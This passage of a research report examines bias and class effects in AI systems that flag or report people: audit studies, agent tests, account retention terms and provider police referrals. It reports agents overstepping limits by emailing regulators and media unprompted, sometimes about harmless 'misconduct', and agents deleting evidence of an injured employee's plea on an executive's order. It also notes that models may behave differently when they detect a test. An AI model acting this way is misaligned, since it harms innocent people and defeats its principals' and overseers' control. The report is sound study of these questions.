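| Model | No crime, majority-White areas | No crime, other areas | Crime, majority-White areas | Crime, other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.0% | 13.6% | 35.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 38.1% | 39.2% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.9% | 45.1% | 47.9% | 45.4% |

False-alarm rates differed only slightly between the two kinds of area, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest gap was that Gemini recommended reporting real crimes more often in majority-White areas.

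The unadjusted comparison uses neighborhoods as they are, while the adjusted one compares hypothetical neighborhoods that differ only in race. Gemini recommended calling the police more often where more residents owned their homes, and in American cities these areas tend to be whiter. For example, one area might have a share of White residents 40 percentage points higher than another's and a share of owner-occupied homes 28 points higher. According to the estimates for Gemini, the difference in race would lower the rate of police recommendations by about six points, and the difference in ownership would raise it by about six. The unadjusted rates would be about equal, even though the adjusted estimate for race was negative. The adjusted estimate combines videos with and without a crime, so it does not measure false alarms.

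The unadjusted false-alarm rates are more relevant to who would face a mistaken report. It makes sense to adjust for what the person in the video did, but home ownership in the area has nothing to do with that person's conduct. When someone walks up to a door in a neighborhood of rented homes, the model's response depends on everything visible there, and these models' overall false-alarm rates for innocent visitors were about the same across neighborhoods.

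Short summaries of the study leave out this distinction. Its conclusion states that the models were more likely to recommend calling the police in videos from minority neighborhoods, without mentioning the adjustments. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, describe the result as "neighborhood demographic bias". A news story based on either description would suggest that innocent people in minority areas faced many more false alarms, which the unadjusted rates do not show.

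The study is also one of the few sources of evidence on class. Neither the area's median income nor its home prices had a statistically significant effect on police recommendations. But these two measures are closely related to each other and to race, which makes their separate effects hard to detect. They also describe the area's residents, and the person on camera may live somewhere else.

### Emergency calls

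Guey and colleagues tested 11 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on invented 911 calls. The models gave each call a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialized response). In five pairs of calls, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and didn't mention race in the other. Another five pairs added Islamic dress or a Muslim name to one version, and the last five differed in a person's gender. Each model rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin.

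When the call described violence in progress, these details made almost no difference (0.015 of a priority level on average). In more ambiguous calls, such as one about a man standing near a monument with a backpack, the average shift was 0.207 of a level. Similarly, in the experiments on human reporters, a parent's name mattered most in cases of intermediate severity. However, the models gave nearly all the violent calls the same priority, so a five-point scale could have hidden small biases in those calls.

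Race had small effects that went in both directions. Describing a drunk and aggressive man outside a bar as Black raised the priority by 0.12 in English, but describing a man who had followed a caller home as Black lowered it by 0.22. Signs that a person was Muslim had larger effects. They raised the priority of a call about a bag left in a subway station by 0.39 in English and lowered the priority of the call about the monument by 0.23. Most of that decrease came from a few models, including Claude, which lowered its rating by 1.7 levels. Claude ranked as the second most biased model overall, partly because of this decrease. A police department couldn't use this kind of overall bias score to find out which group a model would over-report.

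The race comparison can't separate the effect of the word "Black" from the effect of describing the suspect at all, because the control version gave no description. A version with a White man would have solved this. The researchers changed only the caller's opening and closing phrases between repetitions, so thirty ratings of one call are much weaker evidence than ratings of thirty different calls. The study shows that newer models still react to race and religion in unclear cases, but five calls per category are too few to establish the usual direction of the effect.

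### Dialect

A system that reads chats usually can't see its users, and most users don't state their race, but their writing may show their dialect. African American English is a dialect with its own regular grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in this dialect and in standard American English, without ever mentioning the writer's race.

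In one experiment, language models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 decided imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. In a second experiment, they had to sentence a murderer to life in prison or to death, and chose death in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The models had no sensible basis for either decision, so the experiments show their bias without relevant evidence, and a real case file would probably reduce the effect.

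When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the newest gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved these descriptions but not the models' associations with dialect, and larger models showed more dialect prejudice than smaller ones. A developer who tested only the models' descriptions of racial groups would have missed this prejudice.

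The problem persists in more recent models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 short messages written in both dialects. The models were 15 percentage points more likely to label the African American English version angry and nine points more likely to label it toxic. All 19 labeled the African American English version angry more often, but the difference was statistically significant in only nine.

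Anger and toxicity are close to what a monitor for violent threats looks for. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor wrongly flags 10% of heated messages in standard English. If the nine-point gap carried over, it would flag 19% of the same messages in African American English. That is nearly twice as many, which is about the largest disparity Sap and colleagues found in older software in 2019. The gap could be much smaller for a monitor that looks for specific plans rather than a hostile tone.

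If the software wrongly flags a message as angry, a human reviewer who knows the dialect could easily dismiss the flag later, but one who doesn't might make the same mistake.

Training may be part of the explanation. Developers use reward models, which score possible answers, to steer a language model toward the answers people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences less well on texts in African American English and often scored these texts lower than standard English ones. Training with such reward models could strengthen a dialect bias, or at least fail to remove it.

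### Names, income and national origin

Tests that change only a person's name find much less bias, and some find it reversed. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* includes such a test of 19 models. They were about one percentage point more likely to describe a person as aggressive if the name was typically Black rather than typically White. Eighteen of the models showed this difference, but it was significant in only one. All 19 rated people with Black names as more employable, the opposite of what researchers usually find when they send fictitious applications to human employers.

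*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications each and found that every model from 2024 or later had either no racial gap or one in the opposite direction from older models. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors could most easily see and left less visible ones alone.

Some of the null results are stronger than others. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage. When models ranked job candidates, it ruled out a penalty larger than about 0.05 of a place. Its tests could not reliably detect penalties below about 0.13 of a place in lending and 0.23 in triage. It also found that the format of a test could matter about as much as the group a name belonged to. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested agents that take actions in the same three fields. Only four of its 34 comparisons remained significant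 after correction for the number of tests, but its sample was small enough that it could have missed moderate gaps.

Developers have good reason to train against hiring bias because it is a well-known concern. They have had less reason to check how a model judges suspects, so these null results may not extend to reporting. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) suggests they may not. Models refused to answer questions about one girl's guilt or punishment, but when given profiles of two girls, they picked one. They were more likely to presume guilt and assign the harsher consequence to the Black girl than to the White girl. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap because the model can't treat both girls alike. A school would create the same situation if it asked a model which of two pupils had started a fight.

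Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared the effects of signaling that a user was Black or White by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. They sent GPT-5.2 and two smaller models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law. Names and earlier conversations made little difference on average, but dialect and explicit labels often changed the answers. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals led to more favorable answers for Black users and others to less favorable ones. The legal questions included whether an employer who withheld overtime pay was breaking the law, so the answer could affect whether a worker makes a complaint.

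These results may mean that models respond to wording more than to race, but that makes little difference to a person the model misjudges. Black users who write in African American English would face more suspicion even if the model had no concept of race, while those who write in standard English might not. Because dialect also varies with education and income, poorer Black users would probably face the most suspicion.

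Models also infer class from text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, models were about two percentage points more likely to judge a person with a Hispanic name to be poor, and 69 points less likely to judge a writer of African American English to be educated. Neither result shows whether a model that judges someone to be poor is also quicker to suspect them of neglect or theft. A direct test would give a model the same suspicious facts about a family in a motel and a family in a large house.

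The evidence on immigrants is similarly indirect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested models on African American English and Black varieties of English from former colonies. The models linked African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive". They also rated speakers from abroad lower, but because of their national origin rather than any apparent threat. A model might react differently to a user who mentions having no visa, because that indicates legal status as well as origin.

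### Agents that report companies

When AI agents have reported wrongdoing in tests, the suspects have mostly been companies. Anthropic described the best-known case in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety document released with the model in May 2025. The model worked as an assistant with email access at a fictional drug company, under instructions to "act boldly in service of your values". While answering a simulated user's simple question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal inspector general, copying the news outlet ProPublica.

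Anthropic saw similar but milder actions when the instructions were less forceful. It considered such reports "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that they could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

Theo Browne, a software developer, then built a test called SnitchBench to see whether other companies' models did the same. The suspect was again a drug company hiding deaths. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) gives some of the results. Models that were told to act boldly and given email contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash contacted the government every time, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

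Willison attributes the result mainly to the instruction to act boldly, and this seems right. In his own version of the test, Claude Opus 4 reported at least 12 hidden deaths to the FDA, while o4-mini, given the same documents, reported seven to the company's own lawyers. The choice of model therefore affected both where the report went and what it alleged.

A later Anthropic study tested 14 models with Petri, a tool that uses one AI system to test another. Reporting depended heavily on how much autonomy the models had and how involved the organization's leaders were, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Some models tried to report "misconduct" that was explicitly harmless. This is direct evidence that models can make false reports, although the article doesn't give a rate.

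On this evidence, AI agents could make reporting less unequal by class. Teachers, hospital staff and benefits officers see many poor families but very little of what company executives do at work. An agent with access to a company's files would see what executives do, and the agents in these tests readily reported them.

### Agents that protect their employer

Agents behave very differently when they are told to put the company first. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) placed 16 models in a fictional cryptocurrency firm, where they monitored employees' messages and had to protect the firm's profits and obey its chief executive. One employee found evidence of fraud, told a colleague about a plan to report it, and went to meet the executive in the basement. Trapped and bleeding, the employee next sent a plea for help. The executive then told the agent to delete everything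 the employee had sent that day.

The agents deleted the evidence in 105 of 160 runs, refused without helping in 39, and called for help in 16. Ten of those 16 calls came from GPT-5.2. Twelve of the 16 models deleted the messages at least once, and seven did so every time. The lack of a direct way to contact the police may partly explain why so few agents tried, but it doesn't explain the deletions.

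Claude Sonnet 4 contacted the government in every run of the SnitchBench version that Willison describes. In the cryptocurrency firm scenario, it never deleted evidence, but it looked for help in only three of ten runs and just refused in the other seven. The different instructions are the most obvious explanation, though the scenarios differ in other ways too.

Agents may also defer to people of higher rank without being explicitly told to obey. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had pairs of agents play roles such as principal and teacher. The agents in junior roles were easier to persuade and more willing to go along with harmful requests. Some of these requests were trivial, such as telling a dirty joke, according to Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*. The effect varied with model size, and prompts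 could weaken it in some models.

*Belief in Authority* (2026) found that labeling a role as an authority swayed groups of agents even when the content of the conversation stayed the same. Expert roles had more influence than roles with formal power. If this extends to suspects, a model might give more weight to a surgeon's explanation for missing drugs than to a cleaner's.

Neither study compared rich suspects with poor ones, so the following points about class are inferences. An agent's employer writes its instructions, and the people who write them can exempt themselves. An agent that watches a warehouse for theft would probably report a worker who takes stock, because the report serves the company. The same agent might ignore a manager who underpays the workers, or help to hide the underpayment. The invented firm justified monitoring its staff by saying that most of them had short-term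 contracts and might not be loyal. Real employers may reason the same way and monitor the people with the least secure jobs more closely.

Human mandated reporters have a legal duty that gives them some protection against this kind of pressure. An AI agent has no such duty of its own, and whether it resists bad instructions depends on its training. GPT-5.2's record suggests that developers can train models to resist at least the most blatantly bad ones.

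The optimistic and pessimistic accounts disagree about who will control the agents. If regulators require independent reporting channels, agents could expose crimes that ordinary employees are afraid to report, but under full employer control they will probably report mostly lower-ranking workers. A useful test, which none of these studies ran, would keep the evidence and instructions the same and change only the suspect's position, for example from chief executive to night cleaner.

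### Limits of staged scenarios

In most of the agent tests, the documents plainly describe fraud. These tests measure how often an agent reports guilty people, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it would report innocent people. Measuring that would require many ordinary files that contain something odd but harmless, such as a strange payment with a good explanation.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Rivasseau and Fung acknowledge this weakness in their own scenario. A scenario in which a drug company neatly documents its plan to kill thousands of people is obviously invented. An agent might report more readily because the story seems to require someone to intervene, or behave better because it expects to be evaluated. Either effect could make the results a poor guide to how agents behave in a real office.

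Repeating one story also makes the results look more certain than they are. A model that deleted the evidence a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten runs. More runs of the same story would solve that problem, but they wouldn't show how the model would behave in a hospital or a school.

Models' answers about what they would do are even weaker evidence, because answering a question about reporting has no consequences, while an agent with an email account can cause the police to go to someone's home. *Mind the Gap* tested several models on 1,296 situations in which someone could report a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models were more likely to favor reporting when asked what they themselves would do than when asked what people would do. Like people, they favored it less when the offender was a friend or relative.

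Most of these tests also used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since changed how their models behave. Anthropic now treats unprompted reports as a fault. The dialect results have persisted across several generations of models, so they are more likely to hold for current ones than SnitchBench's exact reporting rates are.

A paired comparison also shows the model each suspect the same number of times, so it can't detect inequality that comes from monitoring some people more than others.

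## Surveys and account terms that show whose activity AI systems see

How much AI systems see of a person's life depends on whether the person uses AI, what they tell it, what kind of account they have, and whether a school, landlord or employer shares their words with it.

### Who uses chatbots

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and higher-income adults are more likely to use them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 41% of lower-income adults. The age gap was even wider, with 66% of adults under 30 using them and 23% of those 65 and over. Black, Hispanic and White adults used them at similar rates (46% to 49%), while the rate among Asian adults was 70%.

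Census Bureau data from June 2025 show a steeper income gradient. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 40.2% of adults in households earning under $25,000 reported that someone at home had used AI in the past two months, compared with 76.7% in households earning $150,000 or more. White adults reported more household use than Black adults (57.3% against 46.6%), whereas Black adults reported slightly more use in the Pew survey (49% against 46%). The Census question counts use by anyone in the household, so larger households are more likely to report it. Pew's figures are newer and describe the respondents' own use, so they are the better guide to exposure.

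If AI companies flagged every user at the same rate, upper-income Americans would face about 1.6 times as many flags per person as lower-income ones, the reverse of the pattern in child protection. People in rich countries may also face more flags per person than people in poorer ones because they took up chatbots sooner, although OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use found faster growth in lower-income countries.

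### Who confides in them

Most conversations contain nothing to report. In the same OpenAI study, only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. But a monitor is much more likely to flag someone who describes a violent fantasy, drug use in pregnancy or losing their temper with a child than someone who wants a recipe. Intimate use therefore affects who gets reported more than total use does, and the people who use AI this way differ from users overall.

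The clearest evidence of unequal use concerns mental health. The health policy research organization KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults and found that 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 12% of White adults. Among uninsured adults, 30% had done so, compared with 14% of insured adults. Use for physical health did not differ by race or insurance.

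Teenagers show part of the same pattern. In Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, 21% of Black teens said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten Hispanic or White teens. Although the two surveys asked different questions of different age groups, their results are similar for Black Americans but not for Hispanic Americans.

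A rough calculation with invented flag rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each year a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot and one in 10,000 other users. Combining KFF's figures with Pew's figures for overall use gives about 24 mistaken flags per 100,000 Black adults and 15 per 100,000 White adults. Black adults receive about 1.5 times as many mistaken flags, even though the two groups use chatbots at almost the same rate. KFF's category is broad, however, and includes people who only looked up a condition. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, and KFF does not break that figure down by race.

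Age explains some of these gaps, because young adults are more inclined to use chatbots and more likely to be uninsured. This doesn't change an estimate of exposure, because a group that confides more in chatbots is more exposed to monitoring, whatever the reason.

The evidence on class is mixed. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. That seems to conflict with KFF's result for the uninsured, but the Kikuchi survey covered mainly symptoms, lab results and treatments, while KFF's gap is in mental health. Neither survey reports mental health use by income. It is quite possible that richer people ask chatbots more medical questions and poorer people confide in them more, but nobody has shown this. The surveys also give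 no figures for legal advice, although someone who asks about an eviction, a custody dispute or an expired visa can reveal just as much.

Poorer users more often turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor. Among people who had used it for health, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and this rose to 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. Only 42% of people who used AI for mental health later saw a mental health professional. For some of the rest, an AI company has replaced a professional as the one who might report what they say. A doctor who hears about a child in danger must report it, while an AI company mostly decides for itself whether to report.

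People also tell chatbots some things they would not have told a doctor. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 18% of all adults said they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. AI adds to these people's total exposure.

Exposure also depends on which company runs the chatbot. ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*, citing Pew data, reports that teens in higher-income households are more likely to use ChatGPT, while lower- and middle-income teens are more likely to use Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters. If one company reports users to the police more readily than another, the social make-up of its customers will affect who gets reported.

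### What each kind of account exposes

AI companies run automated checks on nearly all accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. Accounts differ mainly in how long the company keeps a conversation and who can read it after a check flags it. The table uses the terms in OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models*. An API is a connection that lets businesses build a model into their own software.

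| Account | How long the AI company keeps conversations | Who can read flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro or Max | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, or up to two years if flagged | Anthropic's safety reviewers |
| OpenAI API, default terms | Usually up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | No time, except for suspected child abuse images | The customer |
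| Claude Fable 5.2 for businesses, default terms | At least 30 days | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer can keep them instead | The customer's own staff |

Records from personal accounts are kept the longest. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for two years and the scores its safety software gave that chat for seven years. If a company uses old scores to judge a new conversation, a mistaken flag could make the next one more likely to reach the police, much as an unfounded report raises a family's score in Allegheny County. Anthropic does not state in its terms whether it uses old scores this way.

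Business customers get more protection from human readers even under the default terms. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can read these customers' stored conversations only for a reason such as a safety flag, and a log that reviewers can't alter records every time they open one.

### Whether money buys a way out

A rich person can't make their activity less visible to OpenAI or Anthropic by paying for a better personal plan. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover Free, Go, Plus or Pro users. Anthropic's retention terms are the same for its free and paid personal plans.

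Organizations can avoid much of the monitoring, though this depends more on the company's approval than on money. OpenAI has to approve each zero-retention customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across many conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's staff do not see the content even when the system flags it, so they could suspend the customer but would have almost nothing to give the police.

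From June 2026, Anthropic at first required every business that used its most capable models to let it keep data for at least 30 days, because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Many firms in regulated industries objected, and Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 of them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can store the data itself, and alerts go to its own staff. Anthropic charges nothing extra, and the customer pays its usual cloud provider for storage. While the system rolls out, eligible firms can have zero retention for their internal work. The companies Anthropic consulted included all of the largest US banks, but nobody consulted users of free accounts in the same way.

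Customers with zero-retention arrangements are still subject to some monitoring. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content, but it promises to warn the customer in writing before withdrawing it. Few people whom an AI company refers to the police can expect a similar warning. Anthropic still runs real-time classifiers on all traffic and can cancel a firm's zero-retention arrangement.

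So better-off individuals can't pay to keep an AI company from seeing their activity, but better-off organizations largely can. That doesn't always benefit well-off people, though. A start-up could build a companionship app on a zero-retention account, and the AI company wouldn't see what any of the app's users did, rich or poor. OpenAI makes such customers responsible for any reporting the law requires, so a smaller company that may have no trained reviewers has to decide what to report.

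### Running a model at home

An individual can still avoid a provider's referral by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters, and running it on their own computer. The conversations then never reach an AI company that could report them. Using the same model through a website does not give this protection, because the website's operator can keep and scan the conversations.

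Small open-weight models run on an ordinary laptop, but large ones need expensive hardware, and setting either up takes some skill. Educated and better-off people are therefore probably more likely to leave monitored services for a model at home, though the surveys don't measure who does. People with something to hide also have more reason to switch, which would make the remaining flags less accurate. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are planning violence, and its monitor flags eight of the ten along with 100 innocent people, so about 7% of its flags are correct. If half of the planners switch to a model at home, the monitor flags four of the remaining five and still flags about 100 innocent people, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct.

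### People who never chose the AI

Institutions put many people's words into AI systems. A hospital may use AI to write up appointments, a benefits office to summarize interviews, and a landlord to answer repair requests. A tenant who writes that the heating has failed and the baby is ill could give an AI agent grounds to suspect neglect, even if the tenant has never used a chatbot. OpenAI sells versions of its products for education and healthcare. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that qualifying organizations can set how long OpenAI keeps their data, but the pupils and patients whose words are in that data don't get that choice.

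Employees who use AI through their employer have less control over their conversations than they would at home. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that people on OpenAI's enterprise accounts can't decide alone who sees their conversations or whether to delete them. Zero retention doesn't solve this problem, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may make it worse, since alerts about an employee go directly to the employer. The privacy protections in these contracts belong to the institution. A hospital's zero retention hides a patient from OpenAI but not from the hospital, whose staff are mandated reporters.

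None of the surveys asked people whether an institution had passed their words to an AI system, and most people probably couldn't answer. The social make-up of the people affected has to be inferred from the institutions they deal with. Benefit claimants are poor almost by definition. Tenants have lower incomes than homeowners on average, and according to the Census Bureau, a little over half of Black households rent, compared with about a quarter of White ones. Patients and pupils are much more socially mixed, although children from poor families rely more on school devices, so the monitoring software described earlier covers more of their activity.

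Much of this exposure already exists, since a caseworker who interviews a claimant can report what she hears. An AI system adds to it when it reads material that no employee has time to read, such as years of repair requests, or when it connects records that different employees hold. The families most likely to have long records with public bodies are also the ones human reporters already see most.

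### Managers and professionals at work

Workplace agents could instead shift exposure toward the executives and professionals whom human reporters seldom observe at work. In a Pew survey, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for work. OpenAI's study found that work use was more common among educated users in highly paid professions, so AI systems probably see the most of their work.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that research agents inside AI companies can read file systems and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that AI monitors can read the logs of human users. It argues that AI agents will increasingly be better able than employees to notice misconduct, because employees will understand less of the detailed work as AI takes it over. It also notes that agents may be unable to observe some violations, such as unsafe working conditions. Fraud and theft of trade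 secrets tend to leave documents behind, but a broken guard rail in a warehouse may not, so agents would be better able to catch a dishonest accountant than a supervisor who endangers manual workers.

More access can also protect innocent people. In one of the essay's examples, an agent notices that someone has removed three safety tests from a program. It looks further and files no report, because two senior engineers had approved the change and better tests had replaced the old ones. An agent that saw only the deletion might have accused an innocent employee. Professionals leave many such explanations in company files, while a tenant or claimant may appear in an institution's records only through complaints and missed appointments. If so, the same agent would clear innocent professionals more easily than innocent claimants.

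Professionals' greater exposure to AI systems leads to more reports about them only if an agent can send what it finds to someone independent. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that companies have little reason to deploy agents that might report them, and that a company could sabotage the reporting channel. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a bank's alerts go to the bank itself. They cover matters such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords, so a manager who was cheating customers would probably not trigger one.

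## Cases and company figures on AI reports to the police

AI companies already refer some of their users to the police. The public evidence consists of the companies' policy pages, one quarterly total from OpenAI and a few cases reported in the press. It contains much more information about how referrals happen than about who gets referred.

### How a company decides to call the police

OpenAI describes its procedure in more detail than Anthropic does. Automated tools flag conversations, using methods such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. Reviewers then look at the flagged conversation and the user's earlier behavior to decide whether to escalate the case to investigators, who decide whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI says that mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

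A flag therefore has to pass at least two human decisions before the police hear of it. In the model of reporting stages, the share of flags that get through human review, h, is then the share that reviewers escalate multiplied by the share of those that investigators refer. OpenAI publishes neither figure, but if reviewers escalated 5% of flags and investigators referred 10% of those, h would be 0.5%. Small differences between groups compound across the two decisions. If one group's flags are 1.2 times as likely as another's to pass each decision, that group ends up with 1.44 times as many referrals per flag.

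OpenAI calls its referral criteria "flexible", which leaves more to the reviewer's judgment. Vague thresholds may make bias more likely to affect decisions, although the evidence from human reporters is limited. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI mentions no way to appeal against a referral, and an appeal would usually come too late to stop a police visit.

Anthropic's policy on government requests allows it to disclose a user's information if it believes an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy how likely the harm has to be. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) complains that the company's policies also leave out who decides and how fast.

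Anthropic tracks some people over time. In July 2026 it told *The Wall Street Journal* about a "person-of-interest process" that helps it notice escalation early, according to *The American Prospect*. Its security staff were already following several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. A longer record can help staff distinguish a pattern from a single outburst. It can also prolong a mistake, because if staff wrongly mark someone as a concern, that person's next angry message will look like escalation.

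Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. The low rate may mean that most of the bans were correct, or that reviewers seldom overrule colleagues at the same company. The figures cover bans of every kind, so they don't show how often the company is wrong about violence.

### What the models may do on their own

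Both companies leave the decision to call the police to people, and in their published rules they tell their models not to do it on their own initiative. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that an AI could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, after exhausting other options. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to more or less rule this out because, it says, Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for such reports. Claude may object, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has given it.

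In late 2025, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, barred models from adopting their own goal of enforcing laws or morality, and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples.

Both sets of rules restrict unprompted reporting by models, but a company can still use a language model to flag users for its reviewers, and a customer can still build reporting into an agent. In the SnitchBench tests, the agents that contacted the government were reporting a drug company's management, whereas provider referrals usually concern people using personal accounts. If models follow the rules, executives will face one less possible source of reports while ordinary users remain as likely to be reported as before, an effect that neither company seems to have intended.

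Anthropic's reasons are still good. An AI agent that knows only some of the facts could accuse an innocent executive as easily as a guilty one, and nobody would check the accusation before the agent sent it.

### Tumbler Ridge

In the case that did most to change company practice, the police received no report. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but made no referral because, according to OpenAI, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police.

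In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account. Its system for catching banned users who come back had missed this.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that if it discovered the first account today, it would refer it to the police. It had made its criteria more flexible and promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, as ministers had asked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April.

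OpenAI wrote in February that it had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the revision probably began after the ban and before the shooting, though people often describe the looser criteria as a response to the shooting. Apparently nobody rechecked the accounts that reviewers had already handled under the older, stricter criteria.

It is unclear whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The Canadian police said that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken away guns, which they later returned. A warning from OpenAI would have added to what they already knew. The same warning about someone unknown to the police would have been harder to assess. Referrals may therefore have more effect on people who already have a police record, and some social groups are more likely than others to have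 one.

The case also doesn't show how many harmless people looked just as dangerous. If reviewers ban 1,000 users over equally alarming conversations and one of them goes on to kill, criteria loose enough to catch that person would also send officers to the other 999. Almost any difference between social groups in who gets reported would come from those 999. OpenAI hasn't published how many users it bans for violence, so outsiders don't know whether the real ratio is higher or lower than one in 1,000.

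British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, relying on a duty to warn that courts have not yet tested against an AI company. In the best-known Canadian precedent, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to reveal that an accused man had described a plan to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, because the danger was clear, serious and imminent. The court did not impose a general duty to disclose such dangers. If the province wins, AI companies will risk damages for staying silent, but probably much less for reporting a mistaken suspicion in good faith. Mandated reporters in the United States already face the same imbalance.

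### OpenAI's count of its referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company didn't disclose which countries or agencies were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, the figures for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations behind the total.

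Provider referrals currently affect very few people, whatever social groups they come from. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 200 referrals a quarter would be roughly one a year for every million users, or fewer if ChatGPT has grown since. By comparison, American child protection agencies receive about 59,000 reports a year for every million children.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives more exact figures for other kinds of disclosure. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 reports to the national tipline for child exploitation and received 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. So it volunteered far more warnings of violence in three months than it received emergency requests in six. Child exploitation reports were about 300 times as frequent as violence referrals. This may be partly because the law requires those reports, but software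 can also recognize a known image far more reliably than anyone can recognize an intention to kill.

OpenAI said its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

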